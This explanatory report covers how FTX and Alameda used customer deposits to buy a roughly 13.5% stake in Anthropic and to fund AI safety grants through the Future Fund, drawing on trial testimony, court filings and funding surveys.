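# FTX's Anthropic stake and its grants to AI safety researchers

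## What were FTX, Alameda, the Future Fund and Anthropic?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, an online market where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies such as Bitcoin. It collapsed in November 2022, when customers asked for their money back and FTX could not pay them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled, and much of the money was gone. About $500 million of it had been spent on shares in Anthropic, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). The same group of companies also used customer money for grants to people who study the dangers of AI, and many of the grants came through a programme called the Future Fund.

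### FTX and Alameda

Bankman-Fried, the son of two Stanford law professors, studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and began his career at Jane Street, a trading firm. He founded Alameda in 2017. It made its early profits by arbitrage, buying a currency on one market where the price was low and selling it on another where the price was higher. FTX followed in 2019. By 2022 its customers were trading around $10 billion to $15 billion a day. WSB-TV reported that it was at one time the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. Well-known investment firms, including Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, bought shares at valuations that peaked at $32 billion.

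FTX and Alameda were separate companies on paper. Bankman-Fried ran FTX until the day it filed for bankruptcy. He stepped down as chief executive of Alameda in 2021, and Caroline Ellison later led the firm, but he remained in charge. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the appeals court's opinion in the criminal case, Parker (2026) recorded that neither side disputed that he controlled both companies and owned a substantial share of each. Gary Wang, his former roommate at MIT, co-founded FTX, served as its chief technology officer, and co-owned Alameda. Nishad Singh was FTX's head of engineering.

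Alameda was also FTX's largest customer and its main market maker. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell, so that other traders can always find someone to trade with. An exchange has an ordinary business reason to give such a firm credit, and FTX gave Alameda a great deal. The arrangement was unusual because one man controlled both companies and FTX was holding other people's money.

### Effective altruism and the Future Fund

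Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give to health programmes in poor countries. Others focus on preventing catastrophes that could destroy humanity, such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control. An early idea in the movement was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the pay. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, put this idea to Bankman-Fried, then a student, who later presented his fortune as money to give away.

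The FTX Foundation was the companies' charitable arm. In February 2022 it launched the Future Fund, a grant programme for work on humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one of its main concerns. Nick Beckstead led the fund's small staff, who chose the projects with advice from MacAskill. Beckstead, a philosopher, had earlier made grants at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, so the staff could fund projects only as long as his companies could pay. The staff resigned in November 2022, the week FTX failed.

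Effective altruism matters here mainly as a social network. Donors, grantmakers and AI safety researchers read the same forums, went to the same conferences and often moved between each other's organisations. So a new donor with billions of dollars could find people to fund within weeks, and they had few reasons to treat him as a stranger. Some of Anthropic's founders and first investors belonged to the same network.

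### Anthropic in 2021 and 2022

Dario Amodei, a former research executive at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees. They wanted to build advanced AI systems and study how to make them safe. That year the company was a San Francisco laboratory of about 40 people, according to the Chinese business article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (roughly, "The most regrettable investment ever"; Huxiu, 2026). It had not yet released Claude, the chatbot it is now best known for.

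Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Both were prominent donors in effective altruism, and Huxiu counts Dario Amodei among the movement's adherents. Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Both men worried about the risks of powerful AI.

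Bankman-Fried's $500 million was about four times the size of that first round, and it bought roughly 13.5% of the company. He became Anthropic's largest early investor, though the founders continued to run it. In November 2026 Anthropic proposed a share price for its stock market listing that would value it at up to about $1.4 trillion, which is why the 2021 investment is in the news again.

None of these connections shows that anyone at Anthropic or the Future Fund knew where the money came from. Prosecutors charged five people in the case, all of whom held senior posts at FTX or Alameda: Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang, Singh and Ryan Salame of FTX.

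### How the fraud worked

A customer who sent FTX $1,000 saw a balance of $1,000. The balance recorded money that FTX owed the customer and had promised to keep safe. Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX did not invest its clients' assets.

Wang testified at the trial that some of the money customers thought they were paying to FTX "went into Alameda's bank account instead". He also said that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" for Alameda into FTX's code. These let the firm withdraw without limit and gave it a $65 billion credit line, so its balance on the exchange could fall far below zero. For example, if Alameda put in $1 billion and took out $5 billion, its account would show minus $4 billion, and the missing $4 billion would be other customers' property. Those customers would not notice, because their own balances would look the same.

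Alameda and Bankman-Fried then spent the money. According to Parker, it went to investments, Alameda's trading losses, political contributions, houses and a lavish lifestyle. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay Alameda's lenders with customer funds and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had him falsify and backdate FTX's revenue figures.

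This evidence calls for some care because an appeals court reviewing a guilty verdict must read the trial record in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and because Ellison, Wang and Singh all testified under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to be useful to prosecutors. But at least one piece of evidence predates any such agreement. Christian Drappi, a former Alameda engineer, described a secretly recorded staff meeting at which Ellison said that Bankman-Fried had decided to repay loans out of customer deposits. Parker noted that on appeal Bankman-Fried did not meaningfully contest the substance of the case against him.

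The best measure of the gap comes from Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame who traced the money for the prosecution. By his figures, FTX owed its customers about $11.3 billion in June 2022 and held about $2.3 billion, or roughly 20 cents for every dollar owed. Other figures differ because they refer to other dates or count other things. Singh said Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX. Bankman-Fried testified that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda's balance was minus $8 billion. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) gives the same amount for the theft.

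Bankman-Fried answered that FTX was short of cash, not wealth. He told the jury that Alameda still owned about $10 billion more than it owed, even after counting its $8 billion debt to FTX, so customers could eventually have got their money back. The weakness in this defence is that most of Alameda's assets were cryptocurrencies, including some that FTX's own companies had issued, and these lost value in the same panic that led customers to withdraw. He testified that the surplus quickly shrank from nearly $10 billion to slightly more than nothing.

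### From the collapse to the present

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic raises $124 million in its first large funding round. |
| Late 2021 | Bankman-Fried puts about $500 million into Anthropic. |
| February 2022 | The FTX Foundation launches the Future Fund. |
| June 2022 | Alameda's assets exceed its debts by about $10 billion, down from more than $40 billion in late 2021. Some of its lenders recall their loans. |
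| 2 November 2022 | A cryptocurrency news site publishes a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers begin to withdraw in large numbers. |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy. John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies, replaces Bankman-Fried as chief executive. |
| December 2022 | A grand jury indicts Bankman-Fried. |
| 2 November 2023 | After a four-week trial, a jury convicts him on all seven counts: two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. |
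| 28 March 2024 | Judge Lewis Kaplan sentences him to 25 years in prison. |

The collapse led to two separate proceedings. In the bankruptcy, Ray and his team took charge of everything the companies still owned, which lawyers call the bankruptcy estate, and began turning it into cash for creditors. They sold the Anthropic shares in 2024. In the criminal case against Bankman-Fried, Kaplan ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion to the government, in addition to the prison term. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the courts treat this order as a punishment, so the estate's payments to customers do not cancel it.

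On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing the jury that his investments were sound. The Anthropic shares are the most striking example. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, notes that they proved lucrative after FTX failed and paid for a substantial part of what customers got back. The appeals court rejected the argument on 12 June 2026 and upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture.

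Its reasoning relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that a person who uses a material lie to obtain someone's money commits fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. FTX's customers, Parker wrote, became victims as soon as their money went to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely expected to return it. The later value of the investments had no bearing on his guilt. The rise in Anthropic's value therefore affects how much creditors could recover, but it does not make the purchase a legitimate use of customers' deposits.

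While the appeal was pending, Bankman-Fried also asked Kaplan for a new trial, in a motion he said he had written himself. In March 2026, prosecutors called it a "transparent attempt" to spread false claims that FTX had been solvent, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, a running record of the case. In April he asked to withdraw the motion because he did not expect a fair hearing from the judge, Law360 reported. A judge had denied the request for a new trial by the time of the appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

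Bankman-Fried has two routes left, one of which is a presidential pardon. The Justice Department's database listed his formal application in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*). He said in a prison interview that he would welcome a pardon from President Trump but had not lobbied for one (Li, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*).

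Bankman-Fried's other route is the Supreme Court. In a petition of 10 September 2026, he asked the justices to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a fraud trial of this kind, and whether the forfeiture breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The second question may be the stronger, because at the appeal hearing in November 2025 the judges suggested that $11 billion might be unconstitutionally large, although they later let it stand. Winning on that question alone would reduce what he owes but not his prison term. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the Court's docket showed no date for a decision on whether to hear the case. Bankman-Fried still maintains his innocence and was serving his sentence in federal prison in mid-November 2026.

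## How did customer money buy a share of Anthropic?

On 29 April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million. About $500 million of this came from Alameda Research Ventures, a company in Bankman-Fried's group. At his trial, an accounting expert traced the $500 million to bank accounts where FTX's customers had deposited their money.

### The Series B round

Young technology companies usually raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time at an agreed price. Rounds are named by letter, and this one was Anthropic's Series B, after the $124 million Series A of May 2021. When Anthropic announced the round, it named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor and said the money would help it build large-scale infrastructure for experiments on the safety of large AI models.

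The announcement named five other investors: Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit organisation. Ellison and Singh worked for Bankman-Fried, and all three held senior posts at FTX or Alameda. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid.

It also described the lead investor as Bankman-Fried, although the legal owner of the shares was Alameda Research Ventures, a Delaware company now called Clifton Bay Investments. Outsiders could not easily tell who owned the shares, and in November 2022 a contributor to *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, an online discussion among effective altruists, guessed that Bankman-Fried held them personally. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract under which the bankruptcy estate began to sell the stake, made the owner public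 in March 2024. John J. Ray III signed it for the seller. Because a bankrupt company owned the shares, the estate could sell them for the benefit of creditors.

### When the purchase happened

Grigera Naón, citing the New York Times, dates the investment to late 2021, but the US government (2023), in a letter to Judge Kaplan shortly after the trial began, dated it to April 2022. The list of contracts at the back of the sale agreement shows that the purchase took almost seven months, which explains the difference.

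| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2021 | The M-SAFE, the contract for the investment, is signed. |
| 4 March 2022 | First amendment to the purchase agreement. |
| 27 April 2022 | Second amendment. |
| 28 April 2022 | The Series B round closes. |
| 29 April 2022 | Anthropic announces the round. |

A SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", is a contract in which an investor pays a young company now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The M-SAFE was evidently a variant. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data vendor's company profile, gives the closing date, and SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) confirms the date of the announcement.

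The date of the payment is less certain. An investor normally pays for a SAFE when signing it or soon afterwards. That would put the payment in the autumn of 2021, which fits the New York Times' account. But the amendments may have changed the terms, and the expert who traced the money gave the jury no date for the transfer. The evidence indicates that Alameda Research Ventures agreed to invest in October 2021 and received its shares in late April 2022. It probably paid closer to the start of that period.

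### The size of the stake

Notice.co gives the Series B price as $11.2261 a share, more than four times the $2.5656 that investors had paid in the Series A eleven months earlier. At the Series B price, $500 million buys about 44.5 million shares. The estate later sold its shares for about $1.34 billion in total. Its first group of buyers paid $30.0045 a share, and if the rest paid about as much, the estate held about 44.7 million shares, almost the same number.

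If Alameda Research Ventures alone bought $500 million of shares, the other five investors together put in about $80 million. In that case, the shares bought by the executives Ellison and Singh would not have been part of the stake that the estate later sold.

The stake was 13.56% of Anthropic, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews. Other accounts give 13.5%. A price of $500 million for 13.56% values the whole company at about $3.7 billion.

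By January 2024 the stake had been diluted to 7.84%: the estate had not yet sold any shares, but Anthropic had issued new ones to others. If the estate's 44.5 million shares were first 13.56% of the company and then 7.84%, the total number of shares must have grown from about 330 million to about 570 million. Notice.co lists about 225 million shares in Anthropic's next two series, C and D, which would account for nearly all of the growth.

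### How Easton traced customers' money

Peter Easton, the Notre Dame accounting professor who measured the gap in FTX's accounts, also traced what happened to the missing money. He presented the results to the jury on 18 October 2023. Four FTX customers (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek, Rabitte and the company Noia Capital) later attached the transcript of his testimony to *Limited Objection* (2024), a court filing that opposed the estate's plan for selling the Anthropic shares.

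Easton used Alameda's bank statements, FTX's internal database, statements from firms that had lent to Alameda, and the blockchain, a permanent public record of cryptocurrency transfers. A team from Brattle, a consulting firm, worked under his direction. Identifying which payments into the accounts came from customers was slow because banks recorded the same person's name in different ways. Easton gave his own name as an example, which might appear as "Peter Easton", "P. Easton" or "Mr. Easton". The team built a database that matched the variants.

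Easton then sorted the bank accounts by use. Customers' money had gone into 47 accounts, including some that belonged to Alameda and to North Dimension, another company in the group. Alameda also had accounts that did not take customers' deposits. To trace an investment, Easton worked backwards from the final payment, looking for the transfers that had supplied the money shortly before.

Some accounts mixed customers' money with other money. For example, a North Dimension account that took customers' deposits had also received money from FTX's own investors. Once $10 from a customer and $10 from an investor are in the same account, nobody can say whose $10 paid a particular bill. Easton therefore calculated the least that customers could have contributed.

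Easton's analysis of Alameda's investment in SkyBridge Capital, a New York investment firm, shows how this worked. In September 2022 Alameda paid $45 million for a 30% share of SkyBridge. Easton found that $438 million of customers' money had flowed into the accounts behind the payment, along with $18 million from other sources. Even if Alameda had spent all of that $18 million on SkyBridge, the other $27 million must have come from customers' money, and possibly the full $45 million did.

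When Easton said that some of the money "may have" come from other sources, a defence lawyer objected that this was speculation, but Kaplan allowed the answer. Easton was uncertain only about who had supplied the $18 million, and his minimum estimate of the customer money used already assumed the source most favourable to Bankman-Fried.

The same subtraction works for other investments that Easton described:

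| Investment | Payment | Money from other sources | Least that customers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyBridge Capital | $45 million | $18 million | $27 million |
| Dave, a financial technology company | $100 million | $2.4 million | $97.6 million |
| K5 Global, a venture capital firm | $300 million | $127 million | $173 million |
| Genesis Digital Assets, a cryptocurrency miner (larger payment) | $550.9 million | $57.4 million | $493.5 million |

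This method needs no rule about which dollars leave an account first, but it depends on a complete figure for other sources. If Easton had missed $5 million from other sources in the SkyBridge accounts, for example, the minimum would fall from $27 million to $22 million. For the larger investments, only a very large error would change the conclusion that customers' money was involved.

### The $500 million for Anthropic

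The Anthropic trace was more direct. Easton told the jury that customers' money had passed through Alameda accounts that took deposits. From there, $500 million went to another Alameda account, which did not otherwise hold customers' money, and that account paid Anthropic. He described the transfer as customer funds and mentioned no other sources, so on his evidence the whole amount came from customers.

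Prosecutors also showed the jury a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried wrote that the group had to wire $500 million to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures bank account. The amount matches the transfer in the bank records, and Alameda Research Ventures later sold the shares. The message is good evidence that Bankman-Fried directed the payment, but it does not show where the money originally came from. The prosecution relied on the bank records to show that.

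Easton spent much less time on Anthropic than on Modulo Capital, a Bahamas hedge fund. For Modulo, he took the jury through individual transfers and said that $292 million had come only from customers. For Anthropic, he summarised a chart in a few sentences. But the defence does not seem to have disputed his tracing. During an argument about political donations, the defence lawyer Mark Cohen told Kaplan that he had no objection to the tracing analysis, only to commentary about the reasons for the donations.

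According to Kavuri and colleagues, Bankman-Fried confirmed in his testimony on 31 October that customers' deposits had paid for the Anthropic shares. This is their lawyers' description of what he said, and the lawyers had a reason to put it strongly because they were arguing that the shares belonged to customers, not the estate. They also quoted an earlier filing in which the estate's managers said the group's ventures were paid for with "comingled and misappropriated funds".

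Easton's trace is direct evidence of which money Alameda spent on the $500 million stake. Alameda's total wealth is much weaker evidence, although the firm was worth more than $40 billion on paper in late 2021 and might seem able to afford the stake without using customer deposits.

FTX ran a spot margin programme, through which Alameda and other users could legitimately borrow from customers who had agreed to lend. Easton also concluded that Alameda had not borrowed enough through the programme to cover its spending. He looked at Alameda's spending as a whole and did not make a separate calculation for Anthropic.

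Easton's analysis of how the group used the deposits also covered payments to charitable foundations.

### What rights the shares carried

Shareholders usually share in a company's value and vote on some of its decisions, such as who sits on the board of directors. A company can also issue non-voting shares, whose owners gain if the company does well but have no vote.

Dario Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety. Big Technology paraphrased Amodei as saying there were enough red flags for Anthropic to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei added that Bankman-Fried's behaviour turned out to be "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined."

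Amodei gave this account almost three years after FTX failed, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been careful. The public documents are consistent with it but do not prove it. The 2022 announcement did not mention voting rights or a board seat. When FTX collapsed, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* noted that Anthropic's governing documents did not appear to be public, and could only suggest that the shares might be non-voting.

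The 2024 sale agreement identifies the shares as Series B Preferred Stock. Owners of preferred shares typically get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closed, but their shares may or may not carry votes. Clifton Bay Investments listed the documents that set out its rights as an investor, including an investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement, both dated 30 January 2024. The court filing does not include the terms of these documents.

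A voting agreement does not necessarily contradict Amodei. Companies often use one agreement for many investors, and it can cover shares that gain votes only if their owner converts them into another class. Any right to appoint a director is also usually in a voting agreement, so the title alone does not settle the question of the board seat either.

Notice.co lists only one class of Series B shares, but divides Series C and D into numbered classes. If that is right, and Bankman-Fried's shares had no votes, either no Series B shares had votes or a separate agreement took away his votes. Both are possible. The timing also supports Amodei. The holder of a standard SAFE is not yet a shareholder, so the investment would normally have given Alameda no votes before April 2022.

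The agreement is clearer about selling the shares. The estate could not choose a buyer on price alone, because the transfer documents included Anthropic's consent and an agreement between the seller, the buyer and Anthropic. Each buyer also had to accept the original investor's obligations and limits. This gave Anthropic a say in who would replace FTX as a shareholder, whether or not the shares had voting rights.

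### What Anthropic knew

Amodei's account shows that he had doubts about Bankman-Fried before taking the money, but not that he suspected theft. "Red flags" could mean many things short of a crime, such as recklessness or a poorly organised business. His remark that the truth was far worse than he had imagined suggests that he did not foresee the fraud.

The last account in Easton's chain belonged to Alameda and did not hold customers' deposits, so Anthropic would have received the money from an investment company's account, as it would from many other investors. To discover the source, it would have needed the records of earlier transfers in Alameda's bank statements and FTX's database.

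FTX's investors had more reason than Anthropic to examine FTX's finances, since they were buying part of the company. They still valued it at about $18 billion in 2021 and $32 billion in 2022, according to the US government's letter. The letter describes Anthropic only as a company in which Bankman-Fried invested money that prosecutors said he had stolen, and does not accuse Anthropic of taking part in the theft.

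It is still fair to ask why Anthropic accepted $500 million from someone it did not trust with a vote. Keeping him off the board limited his power over the company but did not protect Anthropic if the money was not his to invest. A stricter check on the money's source might have raised questions about Alameda's relationship with FTX. Neither Amodei's account nor the trial evidence on the payment establishes what checks Anthropic made.

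## Which AI safety researchers did the same money fund?

The Future Fund committed about $20 million to work on AI between its launch in February 2022 and that June, and the total may have reached $32 million by August. The recipients included research nonprofits, university professors, prize competitions and many individuals, some of them students. The largest known recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which received at least $6.5 million from FTX. The AI safety grants came to less than a tenth of what Alameda paid for its Anthropic shares.

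### How the Future Fund chose projects

When the fund opened on 28 February 2022, its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year. They wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) that they could "in principle" spend up to $1 billion if they found enough outstanding projects. Kahn (2022) overstated this in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* as a promise of as much as $1 billion a year. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), summarizing Reuters' reporting, said the fund did not disclose an endowment (money already set aside for grants).

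Beckstead's team was very small for a budget of this size. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* counts five officials who resigned in November 2022. Besides Beckstead and MacAskill, it names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Avital Balwit, who had joined full time only in June. So few people could not investigate every project themselves, and they treated 2022 as a year for testing faster ways to give money away. In a progress report that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which it had made by three routes:

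| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen directly by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.

Regranting means letting chosen outsiders give away part of a fund's money at their own discretion. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced the scheme in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* on the day the fund opened. The scheme started with 20 people and grew to more than 100 in April. Each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund set aside more than $100 million for the first six months. Dozens of others could recommend grants but had no budget.

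One of these regrantors might recommend a grant for a student who wanted to spend the summer on AI safety. The staff checked recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, an essay by someone who received a grant this way, describes "some but not much oversight from FTX".

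The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. Paying for volume gave them a reason to make more grants, although more than half had made none by June. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, and the fund kept their names private, so outsiders often cannot tell who decided to fund a particular AI safety researcher.

The open call worked more like an ordinary grant competition. The fund gave applicants three weeks, received more than 1,700 applications, and accepted 4% of them. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already in effective altruism or working on the fund's chosen problems, though the staff had hoped to attract company founders from outside the movement. One AI proposal the staff might not otherwise have considered came from Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell University.

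The fund's staff made far larger grants themselves. They gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Fortune (2022) noted that substantial sums went to groups with close ties to the fund's board.

By June, AI accounted for 29% of the fund's grants but only 15% of the money, less than effective altruism organisations ($34 million) or protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). The fund's total reached $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune.

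### The main AI safety recipients

The fund published many of its grants on its website, which went offline after the collapse but survives in archived copies. Stephen McAleese used the grants database to estimate the fund's AI safety spending in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), a survey of the field's donors.

Other sources record two of the largest payments. The Alignment Research Center disclosed in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received $1.25 million. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded this nonprofit in 2021 to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The payments to the Center for AI Safety became public in October 2023, when the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena for the centre's records, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).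 Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang had founded the centre in 2022, so the money arrived in its first year.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Named source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Not stated | FTX |
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model | Future Fund, regranting |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Alignment theory, with students and collaborators | Future Fund, open call |
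| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Alignment research | FTX Foundation |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | Three years of work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers | Future Fund, regranting |
| ML Safety Scholars Program | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | Future Fund, regranting |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a survey of experts on when AI will outperform people | Future Fund, regranting |
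| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for detecting hidden triggers that change a neural network's behaviour | Future Fund, regranting |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Salary and computing for alignment research | Future Fund, regranting |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | AI safety research | Future Fund, regranting |
| Adversarial Robustness Prizes | $30,000 | Prizes for papers on making AI systems harder to fool | Future Fund, regranting |
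| More than 20 university students | $3,000 to $20,000 each | Summer study and research, mainly in AI safety | Future Fund, regranting |

The last column does not always show who paid. The Future Fund's announcements do not show which company or bank account each grant came from. The Alignment Research Center named the foundation as its donor, while *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), a newsletter article about the collapse, attributed the same grant to the Future Fund. Both can be true, since the fund was part of the foundation.

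The estate's motion described the transfers to the Center for AI Safety as "debtors' funds", according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Ramps Up Restitution Efforts, Subpoenas AI Firm CAIS Over $6.5M Investment*. The debtors are the bankrupt companies, so the phrase suggests that the estate regarded the money as theirs, regardless of which charitable programme had approved it. Digital Money Box is a minor news site that wrongly calls the centre a firm and the donation an investment, but its account of the motion gives the same amount as Bloomberg Law's.

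The individual amounts in the table, excluding the students, total about $16 million. Most of the remaining AI grants were small. Excluding Ought's $5 million, the AI grants made through regranting averaged about $100,000, enough to support one researcher for perhaps a year. The fund's progress report also listed one AI grant of about $5 million, chosen by the staff, without naming the recipient. It may have been part of the Center for AI Safety's money, since the amounts are similar and the dates are close, with the Center's payments beginning in May, but this is not proof.

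Some grants outside AI research also helped AI safety researchers indirectly, so counting only AI research grants understates the support they received. The fund gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides office space for effective altruist organisations and runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

### Money paid and money promised

The fund's lists recorded the grants it had approved but did not show whether the money had reached the recipients. Some awards were for "up to" a certain amount, and the Federation of American Scientists' grant covered three years of work. In late August 2022 the website listed a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, but the entry later disappeared. The June total of $132 million excluded another $25 million of grants that the staff expected to make soon.

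Kahn reported that when the staff resigned, they said they did not expect the fund to honour most of its current grants. According to ABI, some university researchers never received money they had been promised, while others tried to return what they had received. ABI also reported that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, and that university projects had won more than $13 million in total. These figures cover all the fund's subjects, including biology, and come from announcements, so they do not measure how much AI researchers received.

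The evidence of payment is strongest for the two organisations whose grants came to light outside the fund's own lists, the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety. The Alignment Research Center wrote that it had received its grant, had not spent most of it and intended to return the money, so it had no reason to exaggerate the amount. The estate, which had access to the companies' payment records, said the transfers to the Center for AI Safety took place between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Together the two organisations received at least $7.75 million. For most of the other grants in the table, the public evidence is the fund's announcement that it had made them.

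*FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* says that a branch of the FTX Foundation separate from the Future Fund probably also donated to animal welfare and global development, but with "no clear documentation". The Future Fund's $132 million total excludes these donations. It includes some investments, such as $1 million in Manifold Markets, a website where people use play money to bet on future events.

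### The $530 million figure

The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) gives a much larger figure. Its summary line says Bankman-Fried and his colleagues "spent" more than $530 million against the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats the newspaper's figure and breaks it down. Over 70 AI-related organisations had received or been promised money, but $500 million of it was for Anthropic. The newsletter puts the Future Fund's AI safety money at $30 million.

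About 94% of the $530 million that FTX gave to 70 organisations went to Anthropic. The average across all 70 was about $7.6 million, but without Anthropic it falls to a little over $400,000.

The combined figure also counts an investment as a donation. Unlike a grant to a researcher, the $500 million bought Alameda shares that the estate could later sell. The money helped pay for safety research at Anthropic, but it also helped build a company whose products would compete with those of other AI developers.

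The word "spent" in the newspaper's summary line is also misleading, because the total included promised money. If some of the $30 million never reached its recipients, the amount spent on grants was even smaller.

Using the fund's database, McAleese estimated its AI safety donations at about $32 million between February and August 2022, which is close to the newsletter's estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates may not be independent, since the New York Times' reporters could have used the same public list. McAleese left out donations made after 1 August because he expected many of them to go back to the estate. He also warned that his estimate would be too high if the fund had not paid many of the earlier donations.

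### The share of all AI safety funding

Even $32 million was a large sum for this field in 2022. McAleese puts the AI safety spending of the three other main funders in 2023 at about $80 million: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants. McAleese's yearly totals for 2022 appear only in a chart, but the 2023 figures allow a rough estimate:

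| Assumption about 2022 | Future Fund | Other funding | Future Fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three funders gave as much as in 2023 | $32 million | $80 million | 29% |
| The same, plus safety teams at AI companies | $32 million | $112 million | 22% |
| The other three funders gave as much as in 2023, but the Future Fund gave only its June total | $20 million | $80 million | 20% |

The second row includes McAleese's estimate that four AI companies, Anthropic among them, contributed about $32 million a year through their own safety teams. The estimate ranges from $19 million to $54 million because McAleese multiplied guesses about staff numbers by guesses about salaries.

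The Future Fund therefore probably supplied between a fifth and a third of AI safety funding in 2022. The calculation's main weakness is that it substitutes one year's figures for another's. Open Philanthropy's totals vary sharply from year to year because it often records several years of support at once, as with an $11 million grant in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only about $18 million to all causes in 2022, and using that figure instead of $30 million would raise the share in the first row to about 32%. Excluding unpaid Future Fund grants would lower it.

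The calculation also leaves out most university research and many private donors. McAleese's estimates for academic work run from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on what counts as AI safety, and the high figure would reduce the Future Fund's share considerably. But for researchers outside universities and AI companies, the Future Fund was one of very few places to apply for funding.

### What Easton traced to customers' deposits

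At Bankman-Fried's trial, Easton described two charitable payments of $20 million each. The first went to Guarding Against Pandemics, which he called a charitable fund. On 1 October 2021, Alameda transferred money from one of its bank accounts to another, then made the payment from the second account. All the money that had recently entered the first account came from customers, so Easton concluded that the donation "must have come from customer funds". In a Slack message that prosecutors showed the jury, Ryan Salame confirmed that the payment was a donation.

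The second payment went to the FTX Foundation, which received $20 million in five wires from the group company North Dimension on 5 October. That day, money also moved between two Alameda accounts that took customers' deposits. Customers had paid in $25 million the day before, and Easton found no other deposits, so he again concluded that the money must have been theirs.

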